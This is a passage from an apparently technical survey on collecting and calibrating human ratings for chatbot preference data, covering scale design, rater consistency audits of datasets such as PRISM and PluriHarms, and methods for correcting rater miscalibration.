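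Best-worst scaling reached a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for ratings. It matched the nine-point scale's results with three annotations per term instead of ten. The methods were nearly equal on single words, but on positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

In this comparison, making two choices among four terms counts as one annotation, and so does giving one term a number. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure effort. The extra reading hardly matters for two-word phrases, but it would be noticeable to a rater who has to read four chatbot responses before answering.

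### When the two formats disagree about a chatbot

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people graded single responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a separate task, they chose the better of two responses or called them equal. In 58% of 500 pairs, the order implied by the grades did not match the direct choice.

The 58% mismatch between grades and choices is high, since answering at random among the three options would give 67%. But it includes every case where someone chose a winner between two responses with equal grades, and equal grades must have been common, since about 80% of the grades were 5, 6 or 7. The figure also includes ordinary disagreement. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority of three others in the same format, agreement was only 62.7%, even though they counted it as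 half an agreement when only one side called a tie. To isolate the effect of the format, they would have needed to ask for the same kind of judgment twice and subtract that mismatch from the 58%.

Some of the conflict seems to come from the format. The mismatched pairs were closer in quality, as we would also expect from noise, but Bansal and colleagues found examples in which people graded the denser response higher and then chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. The format also affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared the results, the comparison-trained system beat the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained system beat it by 5.3. When people graded the results, the leads were 4 and 5 points.

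In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found a much closer match, with a correlation of 0.90 between raters' preferences and the difference in helpfulness grades. The grades differed by three or four points in 93.4% of strong preferences and by one point in 58% of slight ones. The correlation is higher partly because the same raters gave both grades and preferences in one sitting, and because the researchers combined several raters' answers before calculating it.

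Chance could produce most of the 45.5% of equal-grade pairs in which a preference still appeared, so the figure may not mean that five points are too few. Suppose raters see no difference and, because the form has no tie button, pick one of the two "slightly better" options at random. Three raters then all agree in 25% of pairs. With four raters, keeping the three closest answers produces a winner 62.5% of the time. With five, it always does, because at least three of the five answers must match.

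Each additional rater raises the chance of a false preference by 37.5 percentage points. If the comparisons had the same average of 3.41 raters as the helpfulness grades, random answers would produce a "consistent" preference in about 25 + 0.41 × 37.5 = 40% of pairs with equal grades. The observed 45.5% is not much higher, and the instruction to prefer the shorter response could account for the difference. These pairs may have had fewer raters than average, which would lower the 40% estimate, and some of the preferences are surely real. Even so, the 45.5% is weak evidence that a five-point scale has too few points.

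### Habits on the scale

Some people avoid the ends of a scale. In the truthfulness study, workers put the obviously false statement at the very bottom 39% less often on the 101-point slider than on the three-point scale, and the obviously true one at the very top 47% less often. Part of this difference arises because a 97 on the slider doesn't count as the top. The habit also depends on the task. Bansal and colleagues found that people gave a perfect 7 to a large share of the chatbot's responses, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time.

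Other raters use almost only the ends of the scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) graded questions about scientific papers, some from peer reviewers and some generated by language models. They began with a scale from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, so they switched to yes-or-no ratings.

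The raters were the researchers themselves, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their use of 1 and 5. The items may explain it better. Whether a question points to specific content in a paper is close to a yes-or-no matter, and some of the questions were very bad. In the later yes-or-no ratings, one model's questions passed each test 1% or 2% of the time. When items fall into two groups, ratings at the two ends are accurate and the middle of the scale adds little. Using 1 and 5 therefore doesn't by itself mean that these raters were like Dev, who would give those grades to anything.

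People often round their answers, using a 101-point scale as if it had only 11 or 21 points. On the truthfulness slider, 35% of the scores were multiples of ten, compared with the 11% we would expect if people used every number equally. Nearly a quarter of the scores were exactly 0, 50 or 100. In the forecasting data, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five.

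Rounding to tens does little damage because it moves a score by at most five points, and typically by about three, which is small compared with the differences between raters. Nguyen and colleagues found that when crowdworkers rated translations on a 100-point scale, a translation with an average of 50 could easily get individual scores anywhere from 20 to 80. Roitero and colleagues found that the clusters at round numbers disappeared once they averaged ten people's scores. Rounding to 0, 50 and 100 does more damage, since it turns the slider into a three-point scale.

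Raters may also favour the response they read last. Wang and colleagues offer this as one explanation for Response 2's five-point lead in *HelpSteer2-Preference*; the other is that stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Most of the lead comes from the weakest preference grade, where Response 2 led 18.5% to 14.8%. This fits a small bias, which should only tip close decisions. But Response 2 has a similar lead, 39.3% to 33.9%, in the helpfulness grades that raters gave each response separately. That fits the stronger-model explanation, though it doesn't rule out a bias, because the same people produced both sets of ratings.

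### From short judgments to long responses

Rating a restaurant visit or a two-word phrase is very different from rating two chatbot responses of several hundred words. Preston and Colman warn against generalising beyond their kind of respondents and scales. Someone rating a restaurant already has an opinion to report, while someone rating a long response must first form one by reading, checking facts and deciding how much an error matters compared with a pleasant tone.

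The advantage of comparing is the least safe of these results to generalize. Only the spelling task in Shah and colleagues' experiments required people to search through whole paragraphs, and comparing did poorly there, with 40% errors when guessing would give 50%. People who compared took 144 seconds, while those who counted the misspellings took 525, so the first group probably skimmed. A developer who switches to comparisons to save time on long responses could get the same result. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that comparisons helped most on the phrases that were hardest to rate, so the benefit could also grow with difficulty. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger for a 350-word answer about necklaces.

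The levelling-off beyond five to seven points is more likely to carry over, because it follows from arithmetic whenever ratings are noisy. Take the translation ratings, and suppose that the range from 20 to 80 covers two standard deviations on either side of the average, so that a typical rater is 15 points off. Dividing the scale into equal bins adds a rounding error on top of that:

| Points on the scale | Typical rounding error, out of 100 | Increase in the variance of a rating |
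|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6 | 41% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 15% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 4% |

With errors of this size, moving from a five-point scale to a ten-point scale helps about as much as adding 11% more raters, and moving from three points to five helps about as much as adding 23% more. For an expert whose typical error is only 5 points, five bins would more than double the variance and ten would add a third, so a finer scale would help considerably. The superforecasters are an extreme example of this.

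The calculation assumes that adding points to a scale doesn't make raters less careful. The restaurant ratings and the failed checks on the truthfulness slider both suggest that it does at around 100 points, and tired raters judging long responses could become less careful on scales with fewer points. Five to seven points therefore seems a sensible starting place for ordinary crowdworkers, and extra precision alone isn't a good enough reason to use a slider.

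## Audits of rater consistency and disagreement in existing data

The experiments above recruited their own raters. An audit instead searches existing ratings for raters who judged the same item twice or items on which raters disagreed. Few preference datasets include repeat judgments by the same rater, so there is little data for auditing a rater's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM's scores for chatbot responses and PluriHarms's harm ratings for 150 prompts, both on scales of about 100 points.

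They wanted to know whether such ratings reflect preferences at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same policy question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many of them had no stable opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect the same of some ratings used in RLHF, and sort ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but must still click something. They would exclude it or give it less weight.
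- A constructed preference is one that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can change the answer. They would keep it, with caution, and ask the question better next time.
- A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention, and the remedy is a better form or better screening.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, even if the rater hasn't fully settled it.

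### Identical responses in PRISM

The researchers used an automatic measure of text similarity to find pairs of near-duplicate items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

In the most striking PRISM case, a chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and one participant scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100.

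In about half of the 136 inconsistent pairs the two responses were similar but not identical. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the set to 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model, and classified each one by hand:

| Type | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | The "Hello" exchange |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
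| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 22.0 | A chatbot agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% of cases classed as non-attitudes is a share of the 44 that failed the test, not of all ratings. The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats got similar scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.

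They find it somewhat reassuring that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic content were coded as non-attitudes. But their coding rules treat generic content as a sign of a non-attitude, so the rules nearly guarantee this result. A participant could also have had a reason for each score. A bland greeting is a perfect but dull answer to "Hello", and participants see up to four responses together in the opening turn, so a score may depend on the other responses shown.

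Some of the repeated ratings may not come from separate occasions either. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two responses from the same model side by side, and the two can be identical. One of the published examples, scored 100 and 50, is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which is unlikely to be an opening message. If the participant saw both copies at once, the gap between the scores isn't a change of mind. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which makes me wonder whether some participants left a slider in the middle.

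Kirk and colleagues, who built PRISM, had already looked at exact duplicates and found much more consistent ratings. In 44 cases (a different 44), one participant had rated identical responses to an opening prompt, usually because two related models had produced the same text. The median gap between the scores was 1 point and the average was 5.8. They concluded that researchers should treat gaps smaller than 5 to 10 points as ties. Nearly all of these duplicates appeared on the same screen, so the gaps measure how precisely people place a slider and are little evidence of whether they would give the same score a week later.

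Another claim by Ghafouri and colleagues looks wrong. They write that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs (56.4%), which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. The figure seems to come from a larger pool in the appendix, which has 43,933 pairs instead of 683. That pool contains 14,576 inconsistent pairs with a similarity of exactly 1, yet the researchers found only 65 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts and responses. Pairs in the larger pool were almost certainly matched on prompts alone. Most would then be different answers to the same question, which raters are supposed to score differently.

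### Asking the same rater again

A planned retest avoids these problems. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how chatbots use what they remember about a person, reports one. Participants compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

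Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate if each rater had a real preference and reported it 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It is also close to the agreement between different people that Stiennon and colleagues (72%) and Bai and colleagues (63%) found. The tasks differ, and with only 75 comparisons the true rate could easily be 60% or 75%. Still, if raters agree with themselves about as often as with others, noise could account for a large part of the disagreement in such data.

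Consistency was especially low for "slightly better" judgments, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This supports collecting preference strength, since developers can use it to judge which preferences are likely to be consistent. Stiennon and colleagues found that weak labels were still better than nothing for training.

Some judgments are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeat was within one point of the original. That margin is generous, since two random answers would fall within it 52% of the time, but random answers wouldn't do so every time. Judging similarity probably depends less on taste than judging quality does.

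### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

PluriHarms participants never rated the same prompt twice, so its 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent and expected one prompt in each of the other four to get a higher harm rating. The table counts raters whose two scores differed by more than 15 points.

| Topic of the pair | Expected difference | Average ratings | Gap in the expected direction | Other gaps |
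|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | None | 6.2 and 6.2 | – | 11% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | None | 48.2 and 49.3 | – | 37% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | None | 79.6 and 64.7 | – | 42% |
| Gaining children's trust online | First higher (younger children) | 85.9 and 79.5 | 17% | 3% |
| Children tormenting a cat | Second higher (more graphic) | 68.2 and 74.2 | 21% | 10% |
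| Objects used for self-injury | Second higher (no stated safety purpose) | 63.1 and 68.4 | 21% | 11% |
| Student records | Second higher (more personal details) | 28.4 and 51.1 | 49% | 7% |

The headline figure of 240 inconsistent pairs includes all of these gaps. In 106 of them, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers themselves consider more harmful. Only 113 gaps of more than 15 points are unexpected, or 17% of the observations. (The remaining 21 seem to be gaps of exactly 15 points, which the two counts treat differently.)

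The three equivalent pairs are better evidence, and 16.7% of observations on them differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Even these prompts may not be equivalent. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms by having a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each in the final set. Two very similar prompts are therefore likely to be versions the model wrote to differ in harm. The reactor prompts differ by 15 points on average, which suggests that raters as a group saw a real difference. Without that pair, the share of gaps above 30 points falls to 13%.

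Large gaps were still common. On the reverse-engineering pair, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. If their errors followed a normal curve, about 54% would have differed by more than 15 points, but only 37% did. Most raters were fairly consistent and a minority changed their scores a lot, which looks more like occasional lapses or sudden reinterpretations than constant noise.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

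Ghafouri and colleagues argue that noise in harm ratings skews in one direction, whereas random noise would mostly average out. The more inconsistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points lower than the other half's, and raters' inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with their average rating.

But "inconsistency" here has nothing to do with repeated items. The researchers had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated:

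inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the same size from all the rater's scores)

A low ratio means that the rater gives similar scores to everything in a theme. But the prompts in a theme can range from nearly harmless to severe. A careful rater should score them differently, which raises the ratio and is therefore treated as inconsistency.

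It can also make harsh raters look consistent, because scores can't go above 100. Dividing by the rater's own overall variance doesn't correct this. Suppose five prompts about child harm deserve 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95, and five prompts on other subjects deserve 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45. A harsh rater adds 40 points to every score and a lenient one subtracts 40, within the limits of the scale.

| Rater | Child harm prompts | Other prompts | Average | Ratio for child harm |
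|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 95, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 | 82 | 0.01 |
| Lenient | 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 18 | 0.58 |

Neither rater makes random errors, and their overall variance is the same, but the lenient one looks fifty times as inconsistent. A theme made up of the milder prompts would reverse the result, so the limits of the scale produce the reported link only if the themes lean towards serious harm. They probably do, since the themes are categories of harm and a harmless prompt may not have a theme. The appendices contain no check for this effect, such as dropping scores near the ends of the scale, so the link between noise and leniency is unproven.

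The ratio also depends more on the theme than on the rater. The researchers' own statistical model attributes only about 11% of the variance in the ratio to differences between raters, and about half to differences between themes. They report that age, politics, education and other traits hardly predict a rater's inconsistency, and conclude that developers can't screen for inconsistency in advance. We would expect these traits to predict little if the ratio doesn't measure much about the person.

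The claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts doesn't match the results of the simulation in the appendix, which repeatedly draws five raters and calls a prompt harmful if most of them score it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The published figure is close to the sum, 28 of 150 (18.7%), which includes the flips caused by removing the consistent raters.

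Any split into harsher and more lenient raters would produce some flips. They are more likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues took 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels of harm. The flips also don't show which half of the raters is right.

### Would better models, more raters or attention checks be enough?

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that existing statistical models could absorb inconsistency by giving each rater and item its own parameters. They agree that such models are available, but reply that the four types of rating need different treatment. A model that treats all inconsistency as noise can't distinguish a rating that carries no information from one that would be informative if the wording stayed fixed. I find this persuasive. They also argue that standard noise models cope badly with noise that leans towards leniency. This argument is weaker,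 because it relies on the doubtful harshness result and because a model can include a term for each rater's severity.

They reply to the objection that errors average out over many ratings by arguing that some errors are systematic. Their data support both points. On the reverse-engineering pair, many raters contradicted themselves, but the two averages differ by only 1.1 points. On the reactor pair, the wording shifted the ratings of the group as a whole by 15 points, and adding a thousand more raters would presumably not remove that shift.

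In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new raters who read responses from PRISM gave average scores within half a point of the original participants' scores, with no detectable difference. Raters who heard responses as audio scored them about 7 points higher.

The third objection is that inconsistent raters just aren't paying attention. The researchers answer that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, but neither the paper nor its appendices analyze those raters separately. Their second answer is that inconsistency varies with wording and content, but inattention could also cause this, since people may skim dull exchanges.

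*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) offers more direct evidence because it recorded how people read the two responses before choosing. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the responses at least twice, which the researchers interpret as indecision. Carelessness and real difficulty both seem to contribute to disagreement, but an attention check catches only carelessness.

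Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. On a job with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, 5% repetition adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting ratings based on these repeats would improve a reward model.

### Disagreement between raters

In most datasets with several raters per item, no rater judges the same item twice, so audits of them measure disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one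 rater who significantly preferred it.

The two datasets aren't directly comparable because MultiPref's four raters compared the responses directly, while for HelpSteer2 the researchers inferred preferences from separate grades. They counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

To find out why raters disagreed, they developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common were:

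| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

The frequency of disagreement does not prove that raters' tastes differ. Suppose all four MultiPref raters truly prefer the same response and each reports this 80% of the time, as in the three-day retest. They would split on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% observed, although the 39% excludes splits with only slight preferences. Pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite responses are harder to explain as noise.

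PRISM allows a rough comparison of disagreement between raters with one rater's own inconsistency. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which different participants had rated exactly the same response to the same prompt. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35 points, against 5.8 when a single participant rated duplicates. Three people scored a chatbot's answer of "yes" to "Does God exist?" at 71, 17 and 17, which looks like a difference of opinion. But eight people gave the same reply to "hello" scores from 21 to 100, which probably has more to do with how they use the scale. The comparison also overstates disagreement between raters relative to one rater's inconsistency, because nearly all the single-participant duplicates were shown together on one screen.

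DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, is better suited to studying disagreement because several raters with recorded demographics judge each conversation. But raters' traits may not explain much about their ratings. In PluriHarms, people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and people who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones, but demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance. Including interactions between traits raised this to 6.9%, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

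### Changes in a rater's state

A rater's judgments may also change with their mental state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose auditing for such changes, focusing more on the effects of stress and distressing material than on ordinary tiredness. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation over ones that move on to practical help.

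Their argument starts by treating the ratings as a mixture from strained and unstrained raters. If a share f of ratings comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of preferring response A by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the reward model learns a score difference of 0.12 when the difference should be zero. Training the language model can then magnify this error if it lets small differences in reward change the model's behaviour a lot.

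Adding more raters who work under the same conditions wouldn't reduce the bias. Correlated ratings also provide less information than the number of raters suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the bias harder to estimate but doesn't change its size.

Nobody has tested the idea on real rating data, and all of these numbers are illustrative. The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from people who compare chatbot responses. The planned pilot study would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, to three versions of one open model and measure how validating the responses are. It involves no raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a positive result wouldn't show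 that strained raters were the cause.

A company with its own rating logs could test the hypothesis more directly by checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts. It would need to account for changes in the prompts, the model and the guidelines. Repeating a few items early and late in a shift would help separate changes in the raters from changes in the items, and would also show whether tired raters become less consistent.

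## Raters who use the same scale differently, and how to correct for it

A rater's stable habits should be easier to correct for than changes of mood, because a developer can try to measure a habit and remove its effect from the ratings. But the correction can do more harm than the habit, especially when raters graded different items or only a few items each.

### Models of miscalibration

Suppose a response has a true quality x and a rater gives it the score y. Most corrections assume one of these models:

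- An offset: y = x + b. Each rater adds a fixed amount b, which is negative for a harsh rater like Ben.
- An offset and a slope: y = ax + b, where a is positive. A rater like Dev, who exaggerates differences, has a large a.
- Any increasing function: y = f(x), as Wang and Shah assume. The rater can stretch, squeeze or shift any part of the scale.

*Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) also allows for classes in between, such as curves that get steeper towards the top. These describe a rater who separates good items finely but gives bad ones similar scores. A wider class describes more raters correctly, but also makes it easier to mistake noise for a rater's habit.

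Offsets can be large. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), four groups of people rated the quality of reviews of scientific papers. The variance of the raters' offsets was 78% of the variance in review quality when the raters were the papers' authors, and 43% to 46% for the other groups. If offsets are the only source of error and the distributions are normal, then when two people each score a different review, the better review gets the higher score about 77% to 82% of the time.

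### Subtracting each rater's average

The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average grade from all of that rater's grades. Suppose Ana would grade four responses W, X, Y and Z as 8, 7, 6 and 5 out of 10, which matches their true order. Ben is two points harsher and would give them 6, 5, 4 and 3. Only one of them grades each response, so its average grade is that rater's grade.

| Who grades what | Raw grades of W, X, Y, Z | Raw order | Grades minus the rater's average | Corrected order |
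|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: W, Z. Ben: X, Y | 8, 5, 4, 5 | W, then X and Z tied, then Y | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | W, X, Y, Z |
| Ana: W, X. Ben: Y, Z | 8, 7, 4, 3 | W, X, Y, Z | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | W and Y tied, then X and Z tied |
| Ana: W, X, Y. Ben: Z | 8, 7, 6, 3 | W, X, Y, Z | 1, 0, −1, 0 | W, then X and Z tied, then Y |

In the first row, the raw grades put the worst response, Z, above Y. The correction puts them in the right order because the two responses Ana rated are as good on average as those Ben rated.

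In the second row, Ben's average is low partly because he is harsh and partly because he graded the two worst responses. Subtracting that average removes both effects, so Y ends up above X. In the third row, Ben graded only one response. A single grade minus its own average is zero, so the correction discards his grade.

To correct for slopes as well, a developer can divide by the standard deviation of each rater's grades, which gives z-scores. This needs even more grades per rater. With only two grades from a rater, the z-scores are always 1 and −1, so in the first row W would tie with X, and Y with Z.

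Experience with these corrections is mixed. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who said the organisers "generally found it significantly harmful" to normalise reviewers' scores. Wang and Shah suggest that reviewers' habits are too complicated for simple models, and that there are often too few scores per reviewer to fit even a simple model. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) describes a calibration model for another conference, which treats the variance of the scores as a sum of separate effects. The previous year's organisers had tried adding reviewers' stated confidence to such a model, but this didn't improve its predictions of held-back scores. Checking a correction this way is useful because one that looks sensible can still fail.

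The most careful test comes from machine translation. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors that a formula then turned into scores. They simulated many small evaluations by drawing subsets of the ratings, and measured how often a repeat evaluation agreed with every significant difference between translation systems in the first one.

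Z-scores made the rankings more repeatable. The gain was often modest when raters shared the work equally and the same rater judged every system's translation of a document. It was larger when a few raters did most of the work, or when a lenient rater happened to judge more translations from some systems than from others. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly. Giving all translations of a document to the same rater helped more, roughly doubling the repeatability of the English–German rankings compared with unrestricted assignment.

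A repeatable ranking can still be wrong. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) found in simulations based on real translation ratings that including a very good or very bad system can change how the other systems rank. Z-scores could cause this, because an outlier shifts the average and widens the spread of grades from each rater who judged it, which changes that rater's corrected grades for everything else.

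### Linking raters through shared items

Having raters grade some of the same responses makes it possible to tell a harsh rater from one who was given bad responses. If Ana gives response W an 8 and Ben gives it a 6, the two-point difference must come from the raters.

If there is no noise, you need one shared item to find an offset and two to find a slope. Suppose Ana rates two responses 8 and 5, and Dev rates them 10 and 4. Dev's ratings differ by six points and Ana's by three, so Dev's slope relative to Ana is 2, and his offset is 10 − 2 × 8 = −6. If Dev then rates a third response 2, Ana would have rated it (2 + 6) / 2 = 4.

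Tan and colleagues prove that this reasoning extends to a whole pool of raters. Each rater starts as a separate group, and two groups are merged whenever they have graded at least two items in common. If merging produces a group that covers every item, noiseless scores with offsets and slopes determine all the true qualities, up to the choice of zero and unit. If it doesn't, in some cases the scores can't determine them.

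When raters' perceptions are noisy, the method finds the qualities and scoring functions that minimize the squared errors in those perceptions. In simulations it picked the best items more reliably than raw averages did. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) also found that correcting for offsets and slopes substantially reduced errors in a simulation with 100 reviewers who each scored three papers. But the simulated reviewers followed the model that the correction assumed, and Langford's real reviewers may not have.

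Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, corrected the seven-point ratings that 15 raters gave to news summaries in OpenAI's summarisation project. Their statistical model has a severity term and separate thresholds for each rater. Before the correction, a large model trained without human feedback had the highest average rating of any model. After it, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both that model and the summaries written by people.

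The change in ranking is hard to interpret. Most raters who worked on an article graded all 19 of its summaries, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's raw average by about the same amount. This casts doubt on the paper's explanation that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately to each system because they couldn't estimate a joint version, and separate fits may not share a zero point. They call the work a proof of concept, which seems right.

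### Keeping only the rankings

If a rater's scoring function can be any increasing function, a cautious developer might keep only each rater's ranking of the responses. Ben, Dev and Ana all rank the necklace responses the same way, whatever numbers they use. The plain Bradley-Terry loss already uses only the ranking when the same person judges both responses.

A developer who keeps only each rater's ranking of the responses loses information about how strongly the rater preferred one to another, and learns nothing from a rater who graded a single response. Many researchers accepted these losses because they believed that, without assumptions about how people use the scale, the scores contain nothing useful beyond the ranking.

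Wang and Shah proved in 2018 that this belief is false. They start with two items and two raters, each randomly assigned one item to score. The raters' scoring functions can be any increasing functions, even ones chosen by an adversary. Neither rater scores both items, so there are no rankings to use, and a method that relies only on rankings must guess which item is better and is right half the time.

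The first theorem shows that every deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same scores, does no better than guessing in at least one case. For example, the obvious rule is to choose the item with the higher score. Suppose both items have true values between 0 and 1, and each rater scores one item. The first rater reports the true value exactly, and the second adds 1. The second rater's item always gets the higher score, so the rule is right only when that rater happens to have the better item, which is half the time.

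Any other deterministic rule must sometimes choose the item with the lower score. The opponent can then choose two raters who use the same scale and two items that produce exactly those scores. The rule picks the worse item in at least one of the two possible assignments, so it too is wrong at least half the time.

A randomised rule escapes this trap:

chance of choosing the higher-scored item = (1 + w(gap)) / 2

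Here "gap" is the difference between the scores, and w is any function that increases from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows, such as w(x) = x / (1 + x). With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the gap is 0.5 and w is 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3, so the rule chooses the higher-scored item with probability 2/3.

To see why this helps, suppose the true values are 0.9 and 0.4 and the second rater again adds 1:

| Who scores the better item | Score of the better item | Score of the worse item | Chance of choosing the better item |
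|---|---|---|---|
| The first rater | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1/3 |
| The second rater | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4/5 |

The average is 57%. The gap is 1.5 when the second rater's bias adds to the true difference, and 0.5 when the bias opposes and outweighs it. The rule assigns higher confidence to larger gaps, so its confidence is higher in the assignment where the higher score is right.

This works for any increasing functions. Call the better item's lead in the first assignment g1 and its lead in the second g2, counting a deficit as negative. Adding them up and rearranging gives:

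g1 + g2 = (first rater's score for the better item − first rater's score for the worse item) + (the same difference for the second rater)

Both brackets are positive because each rater would score the better item higher. So if the better item trails in one assignment, it leads by a larger margin in the other. The deterministic rule depends only on which item has the higher score, so it can't use this difference in margins.

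If the second rater adds 100 instead of 1, the rule's chance of success is only 50.002%. The rule also does worse than always choosing the higher score when raters are well calibrated. In a simulation by Wang and Shah, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both raters reported true values, a case where always choosing the higher score makes no errors. When one rater added 1, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, while always choosing the higher score does no better than guessing.

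Adding raters doesn't guarantee that comparing average or median scores will beat guessing. Suppose four raters add 0, 1, 2 and 6 to true values between 0 and 1, and two of them score one item while the other two score another. The item scored by the rater who adds 6 will have the higher average, regardless of quality. Wang and Shah construct such cases for any number of raters, and similar ones for the median. Their own rule beats guessing in every case if the developer pairs up the raters, applies the rule to each pair and takes a majority vote. They also extend it to rankings of more than two items, where it decides the order of neighbouring items that no rater has compared directly.

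These theorems show that scores contain extra information, but I wouldn't use the rule on chatbot ratings. It protects against an opponent who chooses how each rater uses the scale, while the peer-review figures above suggest that the higher score is usually right. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's scores may not match their own rankings, and focus on work such as peer review, where people spend real time on each item. Paid raters of chatbot responses fall between the two, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that some of them contradict themselves on near-identical items.

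### Giving raters different scales on purpose

If every item gets the same mix of raters, some differences between them can help.

In *Two is better than one*, Shan, Sun and Wang (2026) study yes-or-no ratings where the designer can change the wording of the question. For example, the designer might ask some people whether an experience was above average and others whether it was the best they have ever had. They measure accuracy as the share of item pairs the ratings order correctly minus the share they order incorrectly, with ties counting as zero.

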